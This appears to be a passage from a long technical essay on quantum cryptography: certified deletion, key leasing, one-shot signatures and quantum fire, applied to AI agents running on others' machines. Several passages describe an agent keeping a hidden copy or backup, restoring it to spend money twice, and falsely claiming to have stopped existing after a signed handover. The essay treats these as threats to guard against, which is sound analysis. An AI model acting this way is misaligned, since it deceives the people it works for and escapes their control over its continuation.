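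### Why an encrypted program with a built-in decryptor fails

In *Software with Certified Deletion* (2023), Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues set a stronger goal: a program that Bob can run freely on his own machine, then delete in a way that destroys the information itself. A natural design starts from the deletable encryption described earlier, which hides each bit behind the parity of the data qubits. Alice encrypts the text of the program C this way and gives Bob the encrypted program, along with an obfuscated program that contains the decryption key. Bob feeds the qubits and an input x to the obfuscated program, which decrypts C internally and outputs only C(x). To delete C, he measures the qubits in the Hadamard basis.

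The first problem is that Bob can edit C without reading it. Flipping one data qubit flips the parity, which changes one bit of the program's text. Suppose C₀ ends with a gate that does nothing and C₁ ends with two NOT gates, which cancel out. The two programs give the same answers, so an obfuscated version should not reveal which one Bob has. But if he removes the last gate and the answers flip, he knows he had C₁. With more elaborate edits, he might recover the whole program.

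Alice could make the obfuscated program compare the data qubits with her records and stop if any have changed. Unfortunately, this check lets Bob find out which qubits hold data. Take the eight-qubit example from the section on encrypted data:

|1⟩ |+⟩ |−⟩ |1⟩ |0⟩ |+⟩ |1⟩ |−⟩

Bob swaps 0 and 1 on the first qubit, turning |1⟩ into |0⟩. The program stops, so he knows position 1 holds data, and he swaps the qubit back. He then does the same to the second qubit, which is |+⟩. The swap leaves |+⟩ unchanged, so the program runs as usual and position 2 must be a check position. Check qubits in the state |−⟩ give the same result, because the swap only changes their overall sign, which has no observable effect. After eight tests Bob knows that positions 1, 4, 5 and 7 hold data. Every result was certain, so none of the tests damaged the state.

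He can now read the program and still produce a perfect deletion certificate. With 128 qubits the attack takes 128 tests.

### A deliberately loose check

Bartusek and colleagues replaced the separate qubits with coset states, which copy-protection also uses. A coset state is an equal superposition over the members of a shifted subspace. For each bit of the program, Alice picks a random subspace S of dimension n/2 and a shift v, and masks the bit with a parity computed from v. The valid strings are the 2^(n/2) members of S, each shifted by v. Flipping any single qubit almost certainly makes every valid string invalid, so the program stops no matter which qubit Bob flips, and he learns nothing about S. To delete the program, he measures in the Hadamard basis and gets a string from the state's second list, which serves as the certificate.

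To check the strings exactly, the obfuscated program would have to contain both S and v. Bob can keep that program after he deletes the quantum state, because it is an ordinary file. If someone later broke the obfuscation, v would reveal the mask despite the deletion.

Alice therefore loosens the check. She picks a random larger subspace T of dimension 3n/4 that contains S, and the program accepts any string in the shifted copy of T that contains the valid strings. With n = 200, there are 2¹⁰⁰ valid strings, 2¹⁵⁰ accepted strings and 2²⁰⁰ strings in all. An invalid string has less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of being accepted, so tampering still fails. But the accepted strings divide into 2⁵⁰ lists, each a different shift of S. The program doesn't reveal which list is valid, so the mask stays hidden even from someone who takes the program apart completely.

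The four-qubit coset state from the previous section is a small example of this. Its valid strings are 0101, 1101, 0011 and 1011. A loose check might also accept 0100, 1100, 0010 and 1010. Suppose the mask is the parity of the valid string whose first and third bits are 0. That string is 0101, so the mask is 0. If the other four strings were the valid ones, it would be 0100 and the mask would be 1. Someone who breaks the obfuscation after deletion finds all eight strings but cannot tell which four were valid, so the mask could equally well be 0 or 1.

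The real program here contains the looser check, which allows the secrecy after deletion to be everlasting. Çakan and Goyal's copy-protection proof also uses a looser check, but only as a step in the argument, and their program keeps the exact one.

The proof must also show that Bob cannot produce a certificate and still keep information about v. The loose check reveals part of v and leaves the rest random. Averaged over the random part, Alice's state is identical to a second state, built on T, whose random part is written in the Hadamard basis. This generalises the fact that an even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ is the same as an even mixture of |+⟩ and |−⟩. Bob therefore behaves the same way whichever state he receives. With the second state, the only efficient way to produce a valid certificate is essentially to measure the random part in the Hadamard basis. Measuring the real state this way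 destroys what Bob could have learned about v.

### What the theorem promises

Bartusek and colleagues assume indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) that resists quantum computers, and one-way functions. Their theorem concerns two programs, C₀ and C₁, that give different answers on only a few inputs. Nobody must be able to find one of these inputs efficiently, even by reading both programs' code. For example, C₁ might always answer no, while C₀ answers yes on one long random password y*. C₀ can check for y* by storing only its image under a one-way function, so the code does not reveal the password.

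The security game has four steps:

1. Alice tosses a coin and sends Bob a protected version of C₀ or C₁, along with the ordinary code of both.
2. Bob runs the protected program as often as he likes, then sends a deletion certificate.
3. If the certificate is valid, Alice tells him y*.
4. Bob guesses which program he had.

If Bob had learned y* in step 2, he could have answered the question by running the program once. By the theorem, after a valid deletion he has at most a negligible advantage over guessing. This holds even if he gains unlimited computing power after step 2, which would let him work out y* himself.

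The impossibility result for general software does not apply here because it relies on functions that anyone with a working program can reconstruct. In this case, even someone who has the full code can't tell where the two programs differ.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that deletion erases everything Bob learned from the program. Before deleting it, he may have run it on any input he could think of and written down the answers. Bartusek and colleagues say that their definition therefore does not prevent Bob from evaluating the program on easy-to-find inputs after deletion. Because there is no way of "looking inside the adversary's head" to see which inputs he tried, the guarantee excludes all such inputs, including any he never tried.

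A broader result has been proved in an idealised model where everyone can query a black box but nobody can open it. Alice can publish a box for any function, and Bob can use it with a quantum key. Once he deletes the key, he can learn nothing more about the function, even with unlimited further queries. He still keeps the answers he has already received.

The main theorem also gives a stronger kind of software leasing, which is secure however the pirate runs the kept program. For instance, a user who returns a valid program for a pseudorandom function has almost no chance of computing the function's output on a fresh random input. Alice can test the returned program by running the deletion reversibly and reading only whether the certificate is valid. A genuine program survives this test, so she can lease it again. She can also publish an obfuscated program that checks certificates, so that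 anyone can verify the deletion.

### What the guarantee costs

Protecting a program takes many qubits. The proof replaces C₀ with C₁ one bit at a time, but a half-replaced program might behave like neither. Alice therefore encrypts two slots, each long enough for the whole program, and one extra bit that says which slot to run. The proof writes C₁ into the unused slot, switches to it, and then overwrites the other slot. Each encrypted bit takes 4λ qubits, where λ sets the level of security. With λ = 128, a program of one million bits needs about a billion qubits. In October 2026 Chung and colleagues extended their more compact certified deletion to coset states, which reduces the requirement to about four qubits per encrypted bit for long programs.

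Bob may also want proof that he has received the right program before he pays for it. In the basic scheme, he can't get that proof by inspecting the classical part, because the quantum state determines what the program does. Bartusek and colleagues offer a version with an exact check, in which the classical part fully determines the program's behaviour. But Bob keeps the classical part after deletion, so the program stays hidden only from someone with limited computing power. The researchers show that this weaker guarantee is unavoidable if the classical part must prove what the program does. A host therefore has to choose between proof that it is running the agreed agent and a deletion guarantee that the owner can rely on forever.

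The guarantee also assumes that Bob receives a single copy, since identical coset states are as insecure here as in copy-protection. *Revocable Encryption, Programs, and More* (Ananth, Mutreja and Poremba, 2025) instead uses an equal superposition over a random set of strings with no other structure. It proves that k copies of this state do not help anyone find k + 1 members of the set without a huge number of queries to a membership test. This allows a user to return many copies of a program, though the proofs require an idealised black box. A user with many copies could also lend a few to someone else and compare the returned ones with the rest, although a dishonest borrower would have a noticeable chance of escaping detection.

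### Computing on hidden data, then deleting it

Alice can avoid iO if she takes part in every computation. In blind delegation with certified deletion, a server computes on encrypted data and later proves that it has erased the data. A program is also data, so Alice can make her program the hidden input and have the server run a general-purpose interpreter on it.

Bartusek and Khurana's earlier protocol was secure only if the server followed the instructions until the computation was over. *Software with Certified Deletion* describes an attack by a server that does not. The server wants to know the first bit of the data, m₁, and prepares

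(|Enc(m₁)⟩|0⟩ + |Enc(0)⟩|1⟩)/√2

where Enc(m₁) is the encrypted bit and Enc(0) is a fresh encryption of zero. It sends the first part to Alice as if it were the answer and keeps the second. Alice decrypts the answer, reads it and sends the register back. If m₁ is 0, both halves decrypt to 0 and reading the answer disturbs nothing. If m₁ is 1, reading it destroys the superposition. The server then measures the qubit it kept in the Hadamard basis. If m₁ is 0 it never gets −, and if m₁ is 1 it gets − half the time. One such result therefore proves that the bit is 1.

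The attack works because Alice uses her secret key before she knows whether the server has behaved honestly. In the repaired protocol, the server must attach a short proof that it carried out the right computation. Alice decrypts only if the proof is valid and the server's input passes the loose membership check. Checking is far quicker than running the computation, since Alice's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

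This protocol assumes only that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, and Alice can request many computations on the same hidden data before asking for deletion. Once she receives a valid certificate, the data stays hidden even if all her stored secrets leak. She stores T and its shift instead of v, so her records don't reveal the mask. But she has to exchange quantum states with the server for every answer. A second version needs only one message each way, and the server returns the answer and the certificate together. This version requires a stronger form of iO, works for only one computation, and lets the server see the output unless Alice masks it.

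### Leasing a decryption key

Many uses of an agent depend on a key rather than on the agent's whole program, and keys are easier to lease. Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing*, start with any public-key scheme and generate two decryption keys, k₀ and k₁. Bob receives the superposition

(|0⟩|k₀⟩ + |1⟩|k₁⟩)/√2

Senders encrypt each message under both corresponding public keys. Decrypting with either half of the superposition gives the same message, so Bob can read it without disturbing the key. At the end of the lease he returns the key, and Alice checks that the superposition is intact.

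Bob could cheat by measuring the key, which gives him k₀ or k₁ as an ordinary string, and returning what is left. This passes Alice's check half the time. Agrawal and colleagues use many such keys at once, so that Bob needs all of them to recover a message. With 40 keys, this cheat succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. After a valid return, Bob cannot decrypt new messages by any method. The guarantee in *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) covers only ciphertexts that he first sees after deletion, not messages he has already read.

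Chardouvelis, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor*, removed Alice's need for any quantum equipment. She sends Bob an ordinary message containing a set of LWE equations and keeps a trapdoor that solves them. Bob uses the equations to prepare

(|0⟩|x₀⟩ + |1⟩|x₁⟩)/√2

and publishes a value y that becomes part of the public key. Either x₀ or x₁ can decrypt, but Bob cannot efficiently find both. To delete the key, he measures it in the Hadamard basis, which gives a random string d and a bit α equal to the parity of d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁). Alice recovers x₀ and x₁ with her trapdoor and checks α. A random guess at α is right half the time, so this scheme also uses many instances and splits each message among them.

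The security proof shows that nobody can efficiently produce both a valid certificate and a working decryption key. Chardouvelis and colleagues prove this by extracting x₀ or x₁ from any device that still decrypts, a method that depends on the details of their LWE encryption. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general method based on watermarks. Alice helps Bob turn x₀ and x₁ into two working keys, each carrying its own x as a watermark that nobody can remove without ruining the key. If Bob could still decrypt after deletion, his device would contain one of the watermarks. The same method works for pseudorandom functions and signing keys, and assumes only LWE. The schemes also stay secure if Alice's verification key leaks after Bob has deleted his key.

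Kitagawa and colleagues give the example of a manager who lends signing authority to a delegate during a holiday. To take that authority back with an ordinary key, the manager must change the public verification key and tell everyone. If the key is leased, the delegate proves that it has been deleted, and the public key stays the same.

None of these leased decryption keys gives everlasting security, because the public key remains in use after Bob deletes his key, and someone with unlimited computing power could work out a decryption key from the public key.

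### An agent on someone else's machine

Suppose a company wants to run its agent on a rival's quantum computer for a month and then be sure the rival has kept no working copy. It has three options.

| Method | What the host can do during the lease | Main assumption | Secrecy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation with certified deletion | Run the agent freely | iO | Everlasting, for hard-to-find inputs |
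| Blind delegation | Compute only with the company's help | LWE | Everlasting, for all the hidden data |
| Leased key | Decrypt or sign for the agent | LWE, if the lessor is classical | Only against limited computing power |

Obfuscation with certified deletion gives the host the most freedom, but its guarantee fits an agent poorly because it covers only behavior on inputs that are hard to find. It would protect a hidden instruction that only a long random password can trigger, but not how the agent negotiates. Two agents that negotiate differently also answer ordinary questions differently, and the host can easily find those questions and may have a month of recorded answers to them.

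Blind delegation protects the agent's parameters whatever the agent does, because the host never sees them unencrypted. If only the company receives the outputs, the host does not see the agent's answers either. But the company must check and decrypt every answer, so the agent cannot act on the host's machine by itself.

A leased key protects less but would be much easier to use, because the agent could run as ordinary software. After the host proves it has deleted the key, any copy of the agent it kept can no longer sign new contracts in the company's name.

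In all three cases, the certificate covers only what the host received. As with copy-protection, the company keeps the ordinary code of its agent and can encode it again for another host. In the scheme of Chardouvelis and colleagues, the lessor can decrypt messages on an ordinary computer throughout the lease. An agent that encoded itself and sent the result to a host could likewise keep its ordinary code, and the host's certificate would be no evidence that the agent had deleted it.

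## Signing keys that even their maker cannot copy

An agent that encodes itself with the schemes for protecting data and programs can still make a spare, because the maker of a quantum state can prepare it again. Quantum lightning prevents this for one kind of state. Anyone can make such states, but nobody, including the maker, can efficiently make two with the same serial number.

*Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (Zhandry, 2017) defines a lightning scheme as two public procedures. One generates a state, called a bolt, and the other tests a bolt without damaging it and reads its serial number. The scheme is secure if no efficient maker can produce two states that pass the test with the same number, even by ignoring the official procedure or entangling the two states. Ordinary quantum money gives a weaker guarantee, because the bank can always print a duplicate note.

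In *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication*, Amos, Georgiou and colleagues (2020) used quantum states that even their maker cannot copy as signing keys. In a one-shot signature scheme, anyone can generate a quantum signing key and an ordinary public key. The signing key can sign any one message, and signing destroys the key. No efficient attacker can find a public key together with valid signatures on two different messages. The public key, message and signature are all classical data, so only the signer needs a quantum computer.

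### Leaving the choice to a measurement

The method starts with a hash function H, which turns long strings into shorter ones. Many inputs share each output, but finding two of them, known as a collision, must be infeasible even for a quantum computer. To make a signing key, Alice does the following:

1. She prepares an equal superposition of all possible inputs x.
2. She computes H(x) into a second set of qubits.
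3. She measures those qubits and gets a random output y. The remaining qubits are now in an equal superposition of exactly those inputs whose output is y, written |ψ_y⟩.
4. She publishes y as the public key and keeps |ψ_y⟩ as the signing key.

Alice knows every step of this recipe, but she cannot choose y. If she runs it again, she gets a different y and therefore a different state. With 256-bit outputs, she would have to make about 2¹²⁸ states before two matched by chance.

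Alice has no easier way to make a second copy of |ψ_y⟩ either, because two copies would give her a collision. Measuring each copy would give a random input whose output is y, and so many inputs share that output that the two results would almost certainly differ.

A signature on the bit m is any input x that begins with m and satisfies H(x) = y. Signatures on 0 and 1 under the same public key begin with different bits, so they are different inputs with the same output, which is again a collision. As long as collisions are infeasible to find, Alice can neither copy her key nor sign twice with it.

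### An example with 16 inputs

This hash function turns four bits into two:

| Output | Inputs beginning with 0 | Inputs beginning with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000, 0001 | 1010, 1011 |
| 01 | 0010, 0100 | 1001, 1111 |
| 10 | 0011, 0110 | 1000, 1101 |
| 11 | 0101, 0111 | 1100, 1110 |

Suppose Alice's measurement gives 10. Her public key is 10, and her signing key is

½ (|0011⟩ + |0110⟩ + |1000⟩ + |1101⟩)

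If she measured this state now, she would get a signature on a random bit. To sign the bit 1, she must first remove 0011 and 0110 from the superposition. Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, do this with two operations on the amplitudes, the numbers that multiply each string in the superposition. A marking operation multiplies the amplitude of every string beginning with 1 by i. An averaging operation then adds (i − 1) times the average amplitude to each of the four. After the marking, the average is (1 + i)/4, so the averaging adds −½ to each amplitude:

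| | 0011 | 0110 | 1000 | 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After marking | ½ | ½ | i/2 | i/2 |
| After averaging | 0 | 0 | (i − 1)/2 | (i − 1)/2 |

The squared size of (i − 1)/2 is ½, so Alice's measurement now gives 1000 or 1101 with equal probability. If she gets 1101, she publishes it as her signature. Anyone can check that it begins with 1 and that its output is 10. Alice is left with only the string 1101, and she cannot recover a signature on 0 from it.

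*Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) describes another way to steer the state. Alice measures only the first bit, which does not use up the key because a signature requires the whole string. If the bit is 1, she measures the rest and has her signature. If it is 0, she tests whether her state is the full signing key. Half the time the test passes, which restores the key. Otherwise the test leaves the key with minus signs on the strings beginning with 1, and she can flip those signs back. She can then try again, and on average she needs two attempts.

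A function this small offers no security, since anyone can list all 16 inputs. Flipping the first, third and fourth bits of an input never changes the output, which would be a flaw at any size because quantum computers are very good at finding repeating patterns like this.

### Finding a suitable hash function

With most hash functions, Alice could not perform the averaging operation, because she has no list of the strings in her key. The test for lightning faces the same difficulty. Zhandry points out that if the test only computed the hash, a cheat could pick a single string x and submit two copies of |x⟩, which would both pass with the same serial number. The test must therefore distinguish a superposition of many inputs from a single input.

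A hash function is called collapsing if no efficient test can do this. Cryptographers usually want hash functions to be collapsing because this keeps other protocols safe from quantum attacks, and Amos and colleagues cite evidence that typical ones are. Zhandry proved that any collision-resistant hash function that is not collapsing can be turned into quantum lightning, but his candidate relied on a new assumption about random systems of quadratic equations.

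Amos and colleagues proposed a hash function in which the inputs for each output form a shifted subspace, as they do in each row of the 16-input table. The signing key is then a coset state without minus signs, and measuring it in the Hadamard basis always gives a string from its second list. For the output 10, that list is 0000, 0111, 1010 and 1101. If a public program can check whether a string is on this list, Alice can do the averaging without knowing which strings her key contains. To do this, she switches to the Hadamard basis, multiplies the amplitudes of the strings on the list by i, and switches back.

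The subspaces must point in very different directions, or the function will have a repeating pattern like the one in the example. They must also fit together without overlapping, and it is hard to satisfy both requirements and prove that collisions remain infeasible to find. The proof by Amos and colleagues contains an error that appears fatal, although nobody has found an attack on the scheme.

Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, found a way around this problem. A secret permutation scrambles the input x. The first part of the result is the output y, and the rest selects a point in a random coset assigned to y. These cosets lie in a larger space where they may overlap, so they no longer have to fit together. Three public programs make the scheme usable:

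- One computes y and the coset point from x.
- One recovers x from y and the coset point.
- One recognises strings on the second list for y.

Alice runs the first program on a superposition of all inputs and measures y. She then uses the second program to erase x, which leaves a superposition of coset points. If she left x in place, its entanglement with the points would spoil the Hadamard-basis step.

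Shmueli and Zhandry first proved security with the three programs as black boxes, which needs no computational assumption. The proof simplifies the programs step by step until the attacker must find a collision in a random function with two inputs for each output. Cryptographers already knew that this takes a huge number of queries. For the plain model, they obfuscated the programs and assumed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), one-way functions and the hardness of learning with errors (LWE). The iO and one-way functions must resist attackers with much more computing time than usual definitions allow. This was the first one-shot signature scheme, and the first quantum lightning, with a security proof from widely studied assumptions.

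LWE, or something like it, is probably necessary. In *On the Cryptographic Futility of Non-Collapsing Measurements*, Çakan, Khurana and colleagues (2025) imagined a device that runs any quantum circuit, measures part of its output and clones the rest. Such a device would break every lightning scheme, because a cheat could use it to measure the serial number and clone the bolt. But they proved that iO and one-way permutations can remain secure even when the device exists. Therefore, no construction that uses only these two tools as black boxes can produce quantum lightning. A related argument gives the same result for one-shot signatures. Publicly verifiable quantum money does follow from iO and one-way functions, so protecting against the maker is harder than protecting against everyone else.

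In the original scheme by Shmueli and Zhandry, Alice needs a separate key for each bit of a message, and signing occasionally fails. Huang and Vaikuntanathan's scheme, first released in October 2025, signs a long message with one key and never fails. The message is encoded in the coset point instead of in x. After Alice steers the first bit of the point to the value she wants, the remaining points still form a coset, so she can steer the second bit in the same way. She does this for every bit of the message and only then measures. The key also needs on the order of λ² qubits instead of λ⁴, where λ is the security level.

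### Trust in the setup

The three public programs contain secrets, and whoever generates the programs could keep those secrets and forge signatures. Amos and colleagues note that the generator may have to destroy a trapdoor after publishing the programs. One-shot signatures therefore protect against the maker of a key but not against whoever generated the programs. Two rival agents would need a setup that neither controlled.

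Small changes to the design can also make the signing key copyable again. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, simplified key generation by leaving out the secret permutation. They found that a cheat could then make a second copy of the signing key by putting an already published y into the starting state instead of leaving y to chance. They fix this by hiding that part of the preparation inside the obfuscated program as well.

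A maker with unlimited computing power could defeat even a sound design by repeating the key-generation procedure until the same serial number came up again. A signing key's exclusivity is therefore guaranteed only while the assumptions behind it hold, unlike a certificate of deletion with everlasting security.

### Chaining keys so that an agent can keep signing

An agent that signs contracts and payments needs more than one signature. Amos and colleagues provide this by making each key authorise its replacement. Suppose a bank records the public key pk₀ as controlling an agent's account. Before signing a contract, the agent generates a new key pair with the public key pk₁. It then uses its old signing key to sign

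(1, contract, pk₁)

For its next payment, it generates pk₂ and uses the key belonging to pk₁ to sign

(2, payment, pk₂)

Anyone who receives the payment checks the whole chain from pk₀ onwards, including that the numbers increase. To make a different payment at number 2, a copy of the agent would need another signature under pk₁, but that key has already signed once. Bitcoin and similar currencies use a shared public ledger to detect when someone spends the same money twice. This scheme doesn't need a ledger, because nobody can efficiently produce a chain that forks.

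This also stops an agent from restoring a backup to spend the same money twice, which is a problem with ordinary digital cash. The agent can still restore its program, its memory and its record of the chain, but it can't have backed up the quantum signing key it would need to spend the money again. The drawback is that if the hardware holding the key fails, the agent loses its authority for good.

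To hand everything over to a successor, the agent asks the successor to generate its own key pair and send the public key, pk_S. The agent then signs

(3, transfer of all resources, pk_S)

Signing the handover message uses up the agent's last signing key, so only the successor can then extend the chain. The two exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages. The successor also sees every earlier link, so the agent cannot have hidden a contract that it signed with the same chain of keys. An agent that wants to give up its authority without passing it on can sign a dummy message numbered infinity, which leaves no valid number for another message. Either message works like a deletion certificate for the signing key. Unlike in any earlier scheme, this certificate is convincing even though the agent made the key itself.

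An agent can also divide its authority using what Amos and colleagues call budget signatures, in which each public key has a spending limit. An agent with a limit of 100 that wants to pay 30 generates two new keys, with limits of 30 and 70, and signs both with its old key. It pays with the first and keeps the second. Verifiers check that the new limits add up to no more than the old one.

A dishonest agent might instead try to split one signing key into two partial keys, perhaps entangled with each other, and give them to two copies of itself. Amos and colleagues defined "single-signer" security to rule this out, and showed that a scheme with numbered messages can provide it. Under this definition, two separated holders who each receive an unpredictable message can't both sign their messages under the original public key. The agent can sign as many messages as it likes, but only from one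 place at a time. Each signature includes the entire chain, however, so signatures grow longer with use.

### Quantum fire: copies that cannot leave as classical data

If verifiers accept chains that branch, the same keys produce quantum fire, which is almost the opposite of quantum lightning. Anyone who holds a quantum fire state, called a flame, can clone it, but nobody can turn it into a classical message from which a receiver could rebuild it. Barak Nehoran and Mark Zhandry introduced the idea, and *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (Casper, Nehoran and Sattath, 2026) gave the first construction with a security proof in the plain model.

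The flame is a one-shot signing key, and its serial number is the public key. To clone it, the holder generates two new key pairs and signs both public keys with the old key. Each new signing key, together with the chain of signatures behind it, counts as a flame with the original serial number. Both clones pass the official test, although they are not identical states.

Nobody can send a flame as a classical message. Suppose the rules allow ten generations of cloning, so at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 flames can exist at once. If Bob could rebuild a flame from a message, he could copy the message and rebuild the flame 1,025 times. Two of the results would contain the same one-shot signing key, and he could use them to sign two different messages, which a one-shot key does not allow. Alice can still give Bob a flame through a two-way conversation. Bob generates a key pair and sends Alice the public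 key, and she signs it together with a new public key of her own. Both then hold a flame.

In an earlier design by Alper Çakan, Vipul Goyal and Omri Shmueli, a flame cannot be transmitted even through two-way classical communication. They also proposed key-fire, in which the flame works as a signing or decryption key. A company could copy such a key among its own quantum computers, but a thief with only an ordinary network connection could not steal it. Huang and Vaikuntanathan found a gap in the security argument and repaired it with their own signature scheme, though the proof still relies on black boxes.

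*Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) restricts who can make copies. In its scheme, cloning a flame requires a second quantum state, called a torch. An issuer could give torches to a few trusted servers so that they, but not ordinary holders, could duplicate credentials when demand rose. A torch is a one-shot signing key, but it survives each use because its holder uses it only in superposition and never measures it. Someone with five torches can enable cloning in at most five separate places, however they process or entangle the torches. The proof also requires black boxes.

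Quantum fire could help keep an agent's credentials from leaking, but it would be the wrong choice for an agent that promises to hand over its authority, because the agent could clone its key before the handover. The other party should therefore insist on a chain that doesn't branch, or on spending limits that fall with each branch.

### One signer among many copies

A chain of one-shot keys controls what an agent can sign, but not whether it can run. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the program itself. In one example, a company wants to give a customer limited use of a powerful AI model on the customer's own machine. Each step of the protected program uses up a quantum token, produces an answer, updates the program's hidden memory and authorises the next token. The customer cannot return to an earlier memory state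 or continue from the same state in two different ways.

Unlike ordinary copy-protection, this would prevent a host from saving an agent's memory and running a second agent from it. A customer could also pass the program on through classical messages, much as an agent transfers its signing authority. But the proof treats the protected program as a black box, and Liu and colleagues leave a plain-model version to future work. As with copy-protection and leasing, an agent that protected itself this way could still keep an ordinary copy of itself.

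The signing chain is useful to an agent's counterpart because it works even if such copies exist. Suppose an agent transfers its account to a successor and then restarts from a hidden backup. The restored agent still has the account details and tries to withdraw the money, but the bank will reject its instructions. So will any contract or machine that accepts only the current key in the chain. The guarantee depends on the bank recognising a single starting key for each account. If it also accepts a password or a second key, a copy can use that instead.

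No one can tell from a signature which copy made it. The original could give its quantum key to a copy, or keep the key and sign whatever the copies ask it to. Either way, the agent's resources remain under one signing authority, and transferring the key to a successor ends that authority for the original and all its copies.

The chain doesn't stop a hidden copy from doing things that require no signature. The copy can think, talk to people, use stolen computing power and share the original's secrets. It can also generate a fresh key and open a new account under another name. The signed transfer would still be valid and the successor would control the old account, but the agent's claim to have stopped existing would be false.

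## Copying an agent from its behaviour

An agent that starts out as ordinary data may have an ordinary copy somewhere, whatever quantum protection it adds later. Suppose instead that an agent's memories and goals have only ever existed in a quantum state, and that nobody, including the agent, has ever known how to prepare that state. The no-cloning theorem then stops anyone from duplicating the agent directly, but someone could still watch what it does and build a second agent from the record.

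### Minds that physics might make uncopyable

Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores the conjecture that physics already makes human brains uncopyable. The conjecture depends largely on whether a brain has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features, such as which neurons fire and when, that holds everything relevant to memory and thought and behaves like an ordinary digital computation. Quantum events beneath this layer would affect it only as random noise, so a scanner could copy a person by copying the layer alone. If brains have no such layer, a faithful copy might require the exact quantum state of some microscopic parts, and nobody can read that state without disturbing it.

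The conjecture requires only that microscopic quantum details are sometimes amplified enough to influence a decision. The brain doesn't have to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson thinks it probably isn't one.

Copyable minds raise awkward questions, such as whether you should let a machine destroy the original you if it could scan you and rebuild you on Mars. Deleting one of several copies of an emulated brain seems at worst like property damage, because someone can restore another copy from backup. Aaronson sees uncopyable minds as the only hope of avoiding such questions, but he warns that the awkwardness is not evidence that minds are uncopyable.

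One reply is that the conjecture, even if true of human brains, would not stop engineers from building minds that anyone can copy. These might include digital imitations of particular people that are good enough to fool their friends, and the awkward questions would then arise for the imitations. He accepted this point, but wondered whether only minds on uncopyable hardware have experiences at all. The difficulty with that idea is that someone could make a copyable mind uncopyable by adding a few unknown quantum details, then ask whether it noticed any change.

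Today's software agents have the digital layer, because engineers design chips so that quantum noise almost never changes a stored bit. Under the conjecture, these agents have no protection from copying, and anyone who wanted an uncopyable agent would have to build one on purpose.

Aaronson also argues that a perfect predictor of someone's choices would amount to a second copy of that person. A choice can depend on anything the person knows, even whether a childhood friend's name has an odd number of letters, so a reliable predictor needs everything that could influence the choice. By this standard, someone could copy an agent by learning enough to predict it, without duplicating its original quantum state.

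### How a host can learn a secret state

In *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain* (2016), the computer scientist Craig Gidney argued that even a mind made of quantum information may be copyable, because it has to interact with the world. A hidden detail matters to an agent only if it eventually affects what the agent does, which requires it to affect a measurement. Whoever runs the agent sees the result of that measurement.

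Suppose the agent runs on a quantum computer that belongs to Eve. She doesn't know the agent's state, and she performs only the operations that its program calls for. Her copying process has four steps:

1. She moves the agent's quantum state onto her computer without reading it.
2. She starts a classical description of what she knows about the state. At first she knows nothing, so the description treats all possible states equally.
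3. She updates the description as the agent runs. When the program performs an operation, she applies the same operation to the description. When the program measures a qubit, she gives less weight to the states that made the result unlikely.
4. Once the description has narrowed to practically one state, she prepares as many copies of that state as she likes.

With a single qubit, the process ends at the first measurement. Suppose the qubit starts in |−⟩ and the program changes it to |+⟩. Eve knows neither state. The program then measures the qubit in the computational basis and gets 0. The qubit is now in |0⟩, and Eve can prepare any number of other qubits in the same state.

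This doesn't violate the no-cloning theorem, because Eve never copies |−⟩ or |+⟩. The measurement destroyed the unknown state and left a known one, which the theorem doesn't forbid copying. Eve's copy still matches the agent, because by then the agent's own qubit is also in |0⟩.

### A random walk with two qubits

An agent could try to protect a secret qubit by never measuring it directly. Let the secret qubit be in the state x|0⟩ + y|1⟩. The agent also has a helper qubit, which starts each round in |0⟩. In every round, the program does the following:

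1. It flips the helper if the secret qubit is 1. The two qubits are then in the state x|0⟩|0⟩ + y|1⟩|1⟩.
2. It rotates the helper to disguise its value. A measurement would now give the helper's old value with probability k and the opposite value with probability 1 − k.
3. It measures the helper and resets it to |0⟩.

If the secret qubit is 1, the result is 1 with probability k. If the secret qubit is 0, the result is 1 with probability 1 − k. Before the round, the odds that the secret qubit would read 1 if measured are |y|² to |x|². Each result changes them:

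Result 1: the odds become k|y|² to (1 − k)|x|²

Result 0: the odds become (1 − k)|y|² to k|x|²

A result of 1 therefore multiplies the odds by k/(1 − k), and a result of 0 divides them by the same number. The log-odds ℓ = log(|y|²/|x|²) then follow a random walk with a fixed step s = log(k/(1 − k)), moving by +s after a 1 and by −s after a 0.

The walk does not keep returning to the middle. The probability of getting a 1 is

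p = k|y|² + (1 − k)|x|² = ½ + (2k − 1)(|y|² − ½)

If k is above ½, then p is above ½ exactly when |y|² is, so the secret qubit tends to move towards whichever of |0⟩ and |1⟩ it is more likely to be measured as. If k is below ½, the step and the bias both change sign, so the qubit still tends to move the same way. The secret qubit almost certainly ends up very close to |0⟩ or |1⟩, and Eve can tell which from her list of results.

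For example, if the program rotates the helper by 75 degrees, k is cos²(37.5°), or about 0.629. Each 1 multiplies the odds by 1.70, and each 0 divides them by the same factor. The table gives the probability that the secret qubit would read 1 for three starting states.

| Lead of 1s over 0s | Started at 10% | Started at 50% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 61% | 93% | 99.2% |
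| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% | 99.94% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 99.997% | 99.9997% |

Eve doesn't know which column applies, but that hardly matters once either result leads by 20, which takes about 77 rounds on average.

### Larger agents and the cost of tracking them

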